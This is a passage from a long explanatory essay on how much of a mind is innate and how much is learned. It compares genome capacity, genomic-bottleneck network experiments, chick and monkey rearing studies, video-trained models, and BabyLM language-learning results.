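6.2 billion ÷ 470 trillion ≈ 0.0013%

That leaves 99.9987% for everything other than the genome, almost exactly Cannell's figure. Applying a value from rat hippocampus to the whole human brain is an extrapolation, but the result is not sensitive to the value used. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower estimate of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse, which would make the remainder about 99.997% to 99.998%.

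So the figure is about right as a comparison of storage, but it is a poor measure of how much of a mind comes from culture, or even from learning. It uses the most that the synapses could hold, so it would be the same for a brain with that many synapses that had learned nothing. The noise that fills most of Cannell's untrained learner contains a great deal of algorithmic information, since no short program will reproduce it, but that information came from neither the genome nor culture. People also learn many things that owe little to culture, such as how to keep their balance.

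The amount of information stored in the genome also doesn't measure its influence on the mind. Reversing the sign of a reward function changes a single bit, but the learner would then seek out what it would otherwise have avoided, and nearly everything it learned would be different. If we counted bits, we would still attribute almost all of the resulting mind to experience. Whether genes can specify human values in a similar way is a separate question, which the ratio of genome size to synapse count cannot settle.

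### Short rules for large circuits

Zador starts from the same arithmetic but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome, and that clever learning algorithms explain much less of it than AI researchers tend to assume. One of his examples is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

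If the genome cannot list connections, it must encode rules for making them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues give a slightly more complex rule, "only connect to nearest neighbors of opposite color". In real nervous systems, molecules on cell surfaces serve as the colours and help nerve fibres find their targets. Evolution can also reuse the rules for one module many times. Cannell agrees, writing that the genome specifies connections between modules, and that although the human primary visual cortex has some 200 million neurons, there is no reason to think its initial design is more complex than that of any other module.

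Zador's most interesting example of a short rule is to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule specifies a very capable network in one sentence, but finding that network takes an enormous search. Cannell could fairly call it a learning algorithm with a reward function. A compact description of a brain is therefore no evidence that its abilities are innate, because "run this learning algorithm on whatever comes in" is also a compact description.

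Zador also gives a reason to expect evolution to favour innate behaviour. He imagines two species whose adults perform equally well. One performs at 98% of the adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it can reproduce sooner. Evolution favours learning when the environment changes quickly or when learning leads to better performance in the end. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

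This argument is more convincing for spiders than for people. Shuvaev and colleagues simulated such a competition, and animals with high innate performance displaced the pure learners within several dozen generations. But they acknowledge that the simulation does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long. Zador himself calls humans an outlier, since we may spend more time learning than any other animal. Cannell similarly told Miller that there is no threshold between a bumblebee, with its million neurons, and a human, and that reliance on learning rises steadily with brain size and lifespan.

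Zador and Cannell also largely agree about the cortex. Zador thinks that most of it may use one basic circuit, and suggests that the genome's small capacity, which he calls the "genomic bottleneck", favours generic rules that work for many tasks. He adds that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. Evolution could have given us a bigger genome, so the limit may be an advantage. The lungfish's genome also weakens Cannell's argument that the energy needed to copy DNA keeps innate code short.

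Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimisation and learning as an inner loop. An animal inherits the results of the outer loop, but a network that starts from random connections has to get everything from its training data, so its training has to cover both evolution and learning. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning". If so, networks' need for large amounts of data may be due more to the lack of an inheritance than to a bad learning algorithm.

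From this he concluded that only a machine structured like a brain could match the range of human abilities. In 2019 he could still write that neural networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning, but language models have since made that comparison out of date. His argument about genomes does not depend on it, because an animal may need to inherit what a machine with far more data can do without.

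### A small network that generates a larger one

Rules like "connect to your nearest neighbours" produce repetitive patterns, but it is not obvious that equally compact rules could produce a rat's fear of the smell of foxes. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea with artificial networks. A small "genomic" network generated the connection strengths of a much larger one, which then attempted a task without training.

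Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, which stand for molecular tags that are present or absent. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network. The aim is to minimise

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the small network, E₀(G) is the error of the large network before it has had any training, H(G) is the size of the small network, and γ sets how much size counts against it. In practice, the experimenters chose a size and then minimised the error.

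They began with a large random network and trained it briefly on the task. Next they trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. It was much too small to store them exactly, so it had to approximate them by finding regularities. They then replaced the large network's connection strengths with this approximation, trained the large network briefly again, and repeated the cycle, 500 times for the simplest task.

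That task was to recognise handwritten digits. A harder one was to sort small colour photographs into ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. An untrained random network scores about 10% on either task.

| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
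| Photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On a video game called BeamRider, performance before training remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

These results show that a storage ratio does not measure how much of a network is learned. At 322-fold compression, the small network contains 0.3% as many numbers as the large one. Cannell's division would make the large network 99.7% learned, yet it recognises 94% of digits before it has learned anything. Its knowledge came from earlier training that stands in for evolution.

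It is less clear how far this carries over to brains. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's connections with little loss of accuracy, so part of the compression may come only from removing unneeded connections. Even 3,500-fold compression is far short of 600,000-fold. They argue that the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, which would allow much greater compression of large networks. But this shows only that the labels would fit, not that the network would still perform well. Each of their genomic networks also encoded a single task, whereas an animal's genome must provide for everything the animal does.

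The tests on new tasks had mixed results. A network with innate knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random network did, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Innate knowledge of photographs helped much more with reading house numbers, cutting training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying the trained network directly worked equally well but transferred 92 times as many numbers. When the experimenters transferred only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed one. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

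Compression also helped simulated cheetahs that the experimenters rewarded for running forwards. Cheetahs trained from a random start often found odd solutions, such as flipping over and gliding on their backs, while those with compressed innate wiring ran normally. They also adapted much faster when the experimenters raised gravity by half.

Innate structure did not make learning faster on the photographs, although Zador had predicted that it would. The compressed networks started at a higher level than the others and then improved along the same curve. Their innate wiring gave them knowledge of a domain but did not improve their learning algorithm.

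The small network copies what the large one learned during its lifetime. Genomes cannot do this, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge, though they argue that the overall effect resembles natural selection. Stöckl, Lang and Maass avoided this problem in 2022. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), they used an evolutionary search to adjust the probabilities of connections between cell types, and the resulting networks could control movement without learning. The 2025 paper proposes a similar search for cortical circuits. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes another variant, in which the genome encodes a range of likely strengths for each connection and the actual strength is drawn at random. This is closer to real development, in which chance plays a part.

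*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) combines the idea with repeated modules. Hamidi and colleagues train one module of 20 to 80 neurons on an easy memory task, such as working out whether the last two digits in a stream of ones and zeros contain an odd number of ones. They then add copies of the module to handle longer stretches of digits. The connections inside each copy stay fixed, and a small network generates the connections between modules. The number of values to learn stays almost constant as the task gets harder, but grows steadily if these connections are trained directly. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated networks also withstood random damage to these connections better than the directly trained ones. Hamidi and colleagues compare copying modules to the duplication of genes in evolution.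 They tested only two memory tasks, so the result supports the idea that repeated parts reduce the information needed to specify a brain, but does not show how much knowledge such a scheme could carry.

### Heritability and the differences between people

Miller's main objection to Cannell came from behaviour genetics, the study of how far genetic differences account for differences between people. He argued that every psychological trait on which people reliably differ has turned out to be heritable, and that a theory of the brain has to accommodate this. He also asked how the theory that the brain is a universal learner could explain schizophrenia, which runs in families, often appears in a person's mid-twenties, and would be strange to blame on bad information.

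Cannell replied that genes can set the learner's large-scale wiring and its "hyperparameters", the settings an engineer chooses before training a network, such as how quickly its connections change. People who inherit different settings will differ in what they learn. Genes can also act indirectly. Tall people are more likely to play basketball, and more curious people may stay longer in education. He thought the debate depended rather arbitrarily on which traits one picked, and asked whether Marxism or typing two spaces after a full stop was heritable, though his own account of indirect effects implies that even Marxism might be.

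Genes could shape cognitive abilities without specifying the brain's wiring. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* presents a model in which no gene codes for the structure of the network that represents the brain. Genes control only how the network gathers data and how quickly its memories strengthen and fade, and evolution produces different cognitive abilities by tuning these settings. The model shows that abilities could evolve this way, but not that brains rely on this mechanism alone. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to a compressed model that development unpacks into an organism. On this view, most traits depend on many genes at once and no gene corresponds to any one part, which helps explain how a trait can be heritable without a gene that describes it.

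Heritability is in any case the wrong measure for this dispute. In its simplest form, it is

h² = V_G ÷ (V_G + V_E)

where V_G is the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people and V_E is the variation that comes from differences in their environments. It describes a particular population, and it concerns only the ways in which the people in that population differ.

A trait can therefore be almost entirely genetic in origin and have a heritability close to zero. People have ten fingers because of their genes, but most people with fewer have lost some in accidents, so genetic differences explain little of the variation. A learned trait can also be highly heritable. Children read only if somebody teaches them, but if every child in a country had the same schooling, most of the remaining differences in how well they read might be genetic.

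The heritability of psychological traits shows that genes influence the mind, which Cannell never denied. It does not show whether people share an innate grammar or an innate mechanism for recognising faces. If everyone had the same mechanism, its genetic variance (V_G) would be zero and no twin study could detect it. An AGI without human innate machinery would mainly lack the parts that all humans share, which heritability does not measure.

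## Newborn animals and neural networks given the same visual experience

Rearing experiments can detect mental mechanisms that everyone shares, which twin studies cannot. If experimenters control everything a newborn animal sees, anything it knows beyond that must have another source, and they can compare the animal with a network trained on the same sights. If data is "all that matters" in the end, as Cannell put it, an animal and a machine with the same experience (D) should develop similar abilities, even if they differ in their prior (P), reward function (U) and learning algorithm (L).

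Justin and Samantha Wood's laboratory at Indiana University tests this with chicks. A chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent, so it can live alone in a chamber where it sees objects only on screens. It also imprints: it becomes attached to an object it sees in its first days and tries to stay near it, so experimenters can tell whether a chick recognises something by watching where it goes.

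### One object, seen from one side

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) builds on an experiment with 35 chicks that Justin Wood published in 2013. The chicks hatched in darkness and went straight into separate white chambers, each with two display screens. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other an unfamiliar one. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, while the unfamiliar object appeared from the angles the chick was used to. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen in the first week. The chicks still recognised the familiar object from the new angles.

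Wood concluded in 2013 that the newborn brain comes with powerful machinery for recognising objects. To find out whether a network could learn to recognise objects too, Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated agent wandered through it, turning its head, while a camera recorded what it would see. For each of the four rearing conditions, they trained networks on 10,000 of these images without labels, then stopped the networks from learning any further. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from the network's output and tested it on angles it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%.

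The first networks were convolutional, which means that they apply the same small feature detectors across the whole image, layer after layer, an arrangement that engineers borrowed from the visual cortex. With 18 layers, five different learning algorithms scored between 68.5% and 82.6%. Pandey and colleagues also varied the number of layers and tested networks that had learned nothing:

| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
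|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | about 80% |

The 34-layer network scored 76.1% with random connection strengths, so most of its performance came from its architecture alone. The architecture acts as a prior because it has two assumptions built into it, that nearby pixels belong together and that a feature is the same wherever it appears. The four-layer network got almost no such advantage from its architecture but still learned the task.

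A vision transformer assumes much less. It cuts the image into patches and learns for itself which patches to relate to each other. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained transformers on up to 80,000 images from the virtual chamber, using the order of the images as their only teacher. For each frame t, training reduced the quantity

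loss = −log { [exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)] ÷ Σₖ exp(s(t, k)/τ) }

where s(t, k) is the similarity between the network's internal descriptions of frames t and k, the sum runs over the other frames in the batch, and τ is a constant, here 0.5. The loss is small when the network describes a frame much like the two frames that follow it and unlike the rest. Successive frames usually show the same thing from slightly different positions, so the network learns to treat those views as equivalent. The transformers matched or exceeded the chicks, although the smallest did less well than the others, and a convolutional network with the same objective beat them by about 7 percentage points. Even this general learner has an assumption built into L, namely that things seen within about 300 milliseconds of each other belong together.

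The test was easier for the networks in one respect, because the classifier learned from labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, whereas the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. With labelled images from only one range, the networks scored lower but still well above chance. In a version without labels, Pandey and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the familiar object and checked whether it made larger errors on the unfamiliar one. It did for the convolutional network and three of the four sizes of transformer.

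The amounts of data are harder to compare. On the rough assumption that a brain takes in ten images a second while awake, a chick sees about 3 million images in its first week, far more than the networks' 80,000. But the networks went through their images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. The experiments show that a bare chamber with one object in it contains enough information to learn from, which nativists had doubted, but they do not show that networks learn from less data than chicks do. The networks that learned from successive frames also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks. Justin Wood and his colleagues withdrew the 2013 conclusion, and now think that the newborn brain needs only a powerful general mechanism for learning from sequences.

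### When the network has to act

These networks received their images passively, whereas a chick controls much of what it sees by choosing where to go. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, gave networks control of simulated bodies in the virtual chamber. The agents could turn and move forwards or backwards, and were rewarded only for encountering something new. Pak and colleagues tried three measures of novelty, with 26 agents per measure in each of the four rearing conditions, or 312 agents in all.

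The agents did much worse than the chicks. Every chick imprinted, and they spent an average of 88% of their time near their object when the other screen was blank. The agents averaged 59%, and only 37% of them imprinted. In the recognition test, 87% of the chicks recognised their object from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen in training.

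This does not necessarily mean that the agents saw less well. Convolutional networks that do not have to act can learn to recognise the object from the same surroundings, though the agents' visual networks had only two convolutional layers. The test also measured where an agent went, so an agent that could tell the objects apart but had no preference between them would fail. A reward for novelty is nearly the opposite of a chick's drive to stay close to the object it imprinted on. The chicks and agents lived in the same surroundings but differed in U, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effects of a different P or L.

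The agents also differed from one another much more than the chicks did, although agents with the same reward ran the same code in the same chamber. Each agent began with different random connection strengths and explored differently, so it collected different data. Chicks plausibly turn out alike because their shared drive keeps bringing them back to the same sights. If so, this innate drive shapes what they know without containing any knowledge of objects.

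### Shape, colour and line drawings

Chicks that grow up with a single object can also sort new objects by shape instead of colour. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on 80,000 simulated views of a rotating object with a different shape and colour on each face. Before training, the networks grouped new objects by colour. Afterwards, networks of every size except the smallest grouped them by shape.

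The networks could do this only if the agent that collected the images moved naturally. When the experimenters shuffled the images, no network learned about shape. The networks also mostly failed when the agent kept its head still or jumped from place to place without passing through the space between. In one condition, the agent could not smoothly approach or back away from the object, and four of ten further networks of one size succeeded, compared with nine of ten when the agent moved freely. The networks needed many connected views of the same object, rather than many objects. This supports Cannell's condition that a humanlike mind needs a humanlike body, because the way a body moves determines what kind of data its owner receives.

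Convolutional networks learned about shape in every condition except those with shuffled images. Their stronger prior (P) made up for poorer data (D), a tradeoff that both sides of the debate should expect.

The transformers had some help too, because the experimenters randomly altered the colours of many training images and turned some grey. This teaches a network that colour is a poor guide to what an object is. Without these changes, networks trained on video from cameras worn by human adults kept grouping objects by colour. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the eye could have the same effect, since human colour vision is concentrated in the centre of the retina. Networks that received colour only in a small central region did learn about shape from the human video. If they are right, part of the human prior for shape is in the eye rather than the brain. This explanation fits chicks less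 well, because chickens have more colour receptors than rods.

A better test of resemblance is whether a network fails where the animal fails. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks learned to recognise objects with normal surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports that transformers trained on successive frames have the same limitation, whereas convolutional networks learn from line drawings without difficulty. This favours universal learning, because the transformers, which have the weaker prior about space, behave like the chicks.

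### Objects that disappear

The same laboratory also produced the result that is hardest to explain by data alone. It concerns object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when something hides it. Jean Piaget thought that infants acquired this expectation at eight or nine months, because younger infants do not search for hidden objects. Later experiments that used simpler reaching tasks or measured where infants look found signs of it in the first few months. By then infants have seen many objects pass behind others, so they may have learned it from experience.

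In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks for four days with one virtual object and nothing that could hide it. The chicks then saw the object move behind one of two panels. Over more than 700 trials per chick, all eight spent more of the first minute near the correct panel than near the other. In a harder test, a panel moved in front of the object and then carried it off to one side, and seven of the eight chicks still went to the right place.

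In the second experiment, the experimenters raised four chicks in a normal virtual world and four in a world where an object that went behind one panel always came out from behind the other. The second world was as predictable as the first, and the chicks raised in it saw thousands of these events and no normal ones. In the test, all four still went to the panel where the object had disappeared, like the chicks from the normal world.

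A learner without a prior should have learned the unnatural rule as easily as the natural one. The experiment is reported in a preprint and had only four chicks in each group, but the result held for each chick individually. A simpler explanation is that chicks go where they last saw the object out of a fixed habit, without any expectation about hidden things. The harder test in the first experiment counts against this, because the object disappeared in the middle and ended up at the side. But the second experiment did not include that test, so we don't know whether the chicks raised in the unnatural world had the expectation or only the habit.

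If the expectation is there at hatching, it need not come from genes that encode information about objects. Wood and colleagues point out that waves of activity cross the retina before birth. These waves hold together and move along continuous paths, much as objects do. Brain cells also strengthen their connections when they fire in close succession, so a general learning rule could acquire an expectation of continuity from the waves. A critical period, after which the relevant circuits stop changing, could then preserve the expectation against later evidence. But the expectation can be only so robust, because chicks raised in an earlier experiment with objects that jumped about in plain view had impaired object permanence.

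On this account, the chick learns from data that its own body generates. It has this knowledge before it sees anything, so the knowledge counts as innate content. But this explanation fits Cannell's hypothesis better than Tooby and Cosmides's, because it needs no circuit designed for reasoning about objects. Cannell had already allowed for some loading of this kind before birth. An artificial network would lack this knowledge unless engineers first trained it on similar signals or it learned the same thing from the world.

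### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Recognising faces is the standard example of a specialised human ability, and primates have patches of visual cortex that respond mainly to faces. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on monkeys raised without seeing any faces, because their caretakers wore masks. These monkeys did not develop face patches, but they did have patches for other categories, including hands, and the general layout of their visual cortex was normal. They also looked at hands more than at faces, unlike monkeys with a normal upbringing.

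These results are strong evidence against the idea that a face area develops regardless of experience. Arcaro's group proposed that the patches appear in the same place in every monkey because the visual cortex starts with a map of the retina and monkeys tend to look straight at faces. Faces therefore keep stimulating the same part of the map, which becomes specialised for them. In this explanation, as in Cannell's "just geography", the location is consistent because the input is.

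By contrast, Yoichi Sugita had reported in 2008 that infant monkeys raised without seeing faces for six months to two years preferred photographs of faces to photographs of other objects. They could also tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they were good at distinguishing the kind they had seen and had trouble with the other kind.

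The two findings are compatible on expertise, since Sugita did not look for face patches and his monkeys' later specialisation depended on which faces they saw. The findings conflict on preference. An innate tendency to look at faces might weaken in animals that see none, or a learned interest in the hands that bring food might outweigh it, but neither explanation has clear support. A crude face detector in the brainstem would be enough to produce the preference Sugita found. It would less easily explain how his monkeys could tell individual faces apart, though a general ability to compare complicated objects might explain that.

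A preference for looking at faces belongs to U or to an animal's reflexes. It is not knowledge of faces, and it affects what the animal knows only by changing D. A machine given a fixed collection of photographs does not need the preference, because whoever assembled the collection has already decided how many faces it contains.

### Voles in cages and infants in scanners

In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics Is the First Law of Psychology*, Tooby, Cosmides and Clark Barrett use an experiment on voles to argue that some abilities need very little experience. They report that the anthropologist Steven Gaulin compared wild-caught voles with offspring that had spent their whole lives in a cage 4,000 times smaller than a vole's normal home range. The offspring navigated as well as their parents. In the wild, males range more widely than females and navigate better. The male advantage was just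 as large among voles raised in identical cages, so extra practice does not seem to explain it.

This rules out the idea that a vole needs a large territory to learn how to find its way. Tooby and colleagues take it as evidence against the general view that sophisticated abilities require extensive experience of the relevant problem. The chick experiments are a reason for some caution, because they show how much an animal can learn in a bare box by moving about and watching how the view changes. A caged vole still turns, runs, and approaches the same corners from different directions. It may have innate circuits for navigation, or a general learning ability that needs only a small space. If males and females really had the same experience, the difference between them must have an innate cause, but that cause could be how they explore or how quickly they learn rather than a better innate map.

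Experimenters cannot raise human infants in this way, but they can scan their brains early in life. In 2026 Rhodri Cusack's group reported that the visual cortex of awake two-month-old infants already responds in different patterns to different categories of object. Infants of that age cannot name things and can hardly pick them up, so these categories cannot first arise from language or from handling objects.

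The finding does not show that the categories are innate. At ten images a second, an infant who is awake a third of the time sees roughly 17 million images in two months, more than the chick networks received, counting repetitions. The infant's architecture, its preference for certain sights and its experience could all contribute to the categories. Scanning infants at birth would help separate these factors, as would comparing infants with networks trained on what infants see.

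### Core knowledge and networks trained on video

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who worked with the Woods on the experiment with hidden objects, has proposed that infants begin with a few systems of "core knowledge". In *What Babies Know* (2022) she describes systems for objects, places, number, geometrical forms, agents and social partners. Each is narrow, appears early, and is also found in other species and in human adults. The object system, for instance, represents things as solid bodies that hold together and move along continuous paths. Much of the evidence is that infants look longer at events that break these rules, such as one object apparently passing through another.

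Spelke's list is shorter than Pinker's and has a different purpose, which is to identify the core knowledge that gets learning started. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that AI supports a modest version of the theory that people learn by gradually adjusting associations, but points out that even nativists like Spelke put learning at the centre of development. The dispute with Cannell is therefore about what the learner starts from. Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, suggests that some core knowledge may be just the ordinary mechanisms of vision and attention that keep track of objects, which would make it closer to architecture than to a set of beliefs about the world.

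In 2025 researchers at Meta tested whether a network could acquire such knowledge from ordinary video. Their network, V-JEPA, learns by predicting its own internal description of hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and measured which it predicted less well, much as psychologists measure how long an infant looks. On a test called IntPhys, V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time, while networks that predicted pixels did much worse. Versions of V-JEPA trained on only about a week of video still did better than chance. A general learner can therefore acquire some of what Spelke considers innate, although its success depends on L as well as D.

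A harder test, IntPhys 2, also appeared in 2025. It uses more complicated and realistic scenes to test whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and remain solid. People were almost always right, but most of the models in the first round of tests did little better than guessing. So the high score on the earlier test probably reflects an understanding that does not extend far beyond simple scenes. People's better performance is weak evidence for innate knowledge, because the adults who took the test had decades of experience, including experience of handling objects, which watching alone cannot provide.

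Neither test shows how human infants come by the same expectations, since two learners can reach the same conclusion from different starting points. The chicks' unnatural world would be a better way to compare chicks with networks. A network like V-JEPA, trained only on video in which hidden objects change places, would presumably learn to predict this. If chicks have a built-in expectation that resists such evidence, their expectations would match the network's predictions after experience of the ordinary world, but not after experience of the unnatural one.

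## How much language children and language models need

Grammar is the most debated candidate for innate knowledge in humans. The linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that it is innate resembles the argument from the chicks that ignored the rule of their unnatural world. In both, a learner ends up with something that its experience does not seem to explain.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) summarises what linguists call the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules. Chomsky concluded in 1965 that nobody could learn these rules just from the statistics of correct sentences. On this argument, innate constraints specific to language, known as Universal Grammar, must rule out most of these grammars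 in advance.

The standard example is how English forms questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", and a child could infer either of two rules from this. One moves the first "is" to the front, and the other moves the "is" of the main clause. The rules give different results only when another "is" comes before the one in the main clause. From "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The second correctly produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", but it requires the child to treat a sentence as phrases nested inside each other. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions like this. The children made mistakes, but not the one that the first rule predicts. Linguists still disagree about how often children hear questions that show which rule is correct.

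The argument also depends on what a learner without Universal Grammar could do. Adults rarely correct children's grammar, so a child gets little direct evidence that a sentence is wrong. But a learner that uses probabilities can also learn from what it does not hear. Suppose that grammar B allows every sentence that grammar A allows and as many again, all equally likely. Each sentence that fits both is then twice as probable under A, and after n such sentences

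P(A | sentences) ÷ P(B | sentences) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × 2ⁿ

Twenty sentences shift the odds towards A by a factor of about a million. The learner still needs a prior, since it must be able to consider A and give it some initial probability. Both sides can agree on this, but they disagree about whether the prior has to contain anything specific to language.

### The size of the data gap

Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much language as a child. Recent models use even more. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English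 word:

36 trillion × 0.75 = 27 trillion words

27 trillion ÷ 50 million = 540,000

A child who heard 10 million words a year would need 2.7 million years to hear that many.

This ratio compares what the two learners received, not what they needed. Qwen3 also learned over a hundred languages, computer code and many facts, and its developers had no reason to stop training it once its English grammar was good enough.

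Counting words also leaves out most of a child's experience. Children see what people are talking about, follow their gestures and get replies when they speak. This probably helps, but it is unclear how much children need it to learn grammar. Blind children learn to talk fluently without seeing objects or gestures. Bazin and colleagues mention that Tsimane children in the Bolivian Amazon hear very little speech addressed to them, though other evidence suggests that such speech matters a good deal for children learning English.

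Evolution may also account for part of the gap. Zador argued that training a network has to do the work of both evolution and learning. If so, it is unfair to compare that training with a childhood alone. But anyone who defends the networks this way concedes much of the nativists' case, because whatever evolution contributed to the child's learning is innate.

### Training models on a child's budget

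Researchers can test how much data a model needs by limiting what it gets. The BabyLM Challenge has invited them to train models on limited data every year since 2023. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) give the current rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Models in the Strict track may learn from at most 100 million words, and those in the Strict-Small track from 10 million, or about a year of a child's listening. Models may go through this text about ten times. Entrants can use the organisers' collection, which includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, or put together their own.

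The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ on one point, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Other tests check whether a model can keep track of objects as someone moves them between boxes, whether people read more slowly when they reach words to which the model assigns a low probability, and whether the model learns words in the same order as children.

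*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for language tasks and for resemblance to people. The organisers trained baseline models for comparison.

| Track in 2025 | Measure | Winner | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Language tasks | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict | Human-likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
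| Strict-Small | Language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Strict-Small | Human-likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Interaction | Language tasks | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Interaction | Human-likeness | BLM | 20.8 | 20.4 |

The baselines that beat both Strict winners used GPT-BERT, the winning method from 2024, which trains a model both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. Most of the 2025 winners also changed how the model learns. AMLM-Hard-Decay more often hides the words that are hardest for the model to predict. Simple Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden. MoEP sends different words through different parts of the network. BLM writes stories that a larger model scores for coherence, readability and creativity. CLASS-IT adds training on instructions and answers. The most popular idea was to order the training text,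 for example from simple to complex, but orders that people designed have not consistently helped.

The 2026 workshop takes place in late October, so for now there are only leaderboard results. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report that their model had the highest public Strict-Small score on 8 September, an average of 42.25 over nine measures. They used an AI system to carry out the research, and its methods included rewording passages more concisely to make room for others. The ten models they compare did little better than guessing on a test of everyday physical knowledge, and some did worse.

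A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry that was in first place when it was submitted, 11 points above its baseline. The entry was trained on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. The rules count the words in that text but not the far larger number of words the large language model was trained on, so the result is useful engineering but poor evidence about what a child could learn unaided.

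### Where small models fall short

Bazin and colleagues compared results from several rounds and related experiments and found that GPT-BERT scored highest on BLiMP, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. Charpentier and colleagues report that some of the small models in 2025 did about as well on BLiMP as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion adjustable connections. A network can therefore learn common grammatical patterns from far fewer than 27 trillion words.

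The results are worse for the rarer patterns on which Chomsky's argument depends. On PoSH-Bench, a test made up of such patterns, a model trained on 10 million words using GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design, scored 65%. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. In another experiment, small networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to adopt the rule based on nested phrases. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute Chomsky's argument, as some researchers have claimed they do, nor prove it. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) think the challenge has shown that a model can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a way that children plausibly could.

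Making training data more like children's experience has so far done little to help language models, though it ought to help if children depend on that richer experience. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as those trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Choshen and colleagues report that no earlier entry trained on pictures as well as text beat the baselines, and no entry trained through interaction with another model beat the Strict entries. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for living among people, and the organisers suspect that the image processing they supplied held some entries back. The comparison with Wikipedia is stronger evidence. Either the two kinds of text are equally informative about grammar, or children respond to something in speech that these networks do not use.

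### A prior without rules

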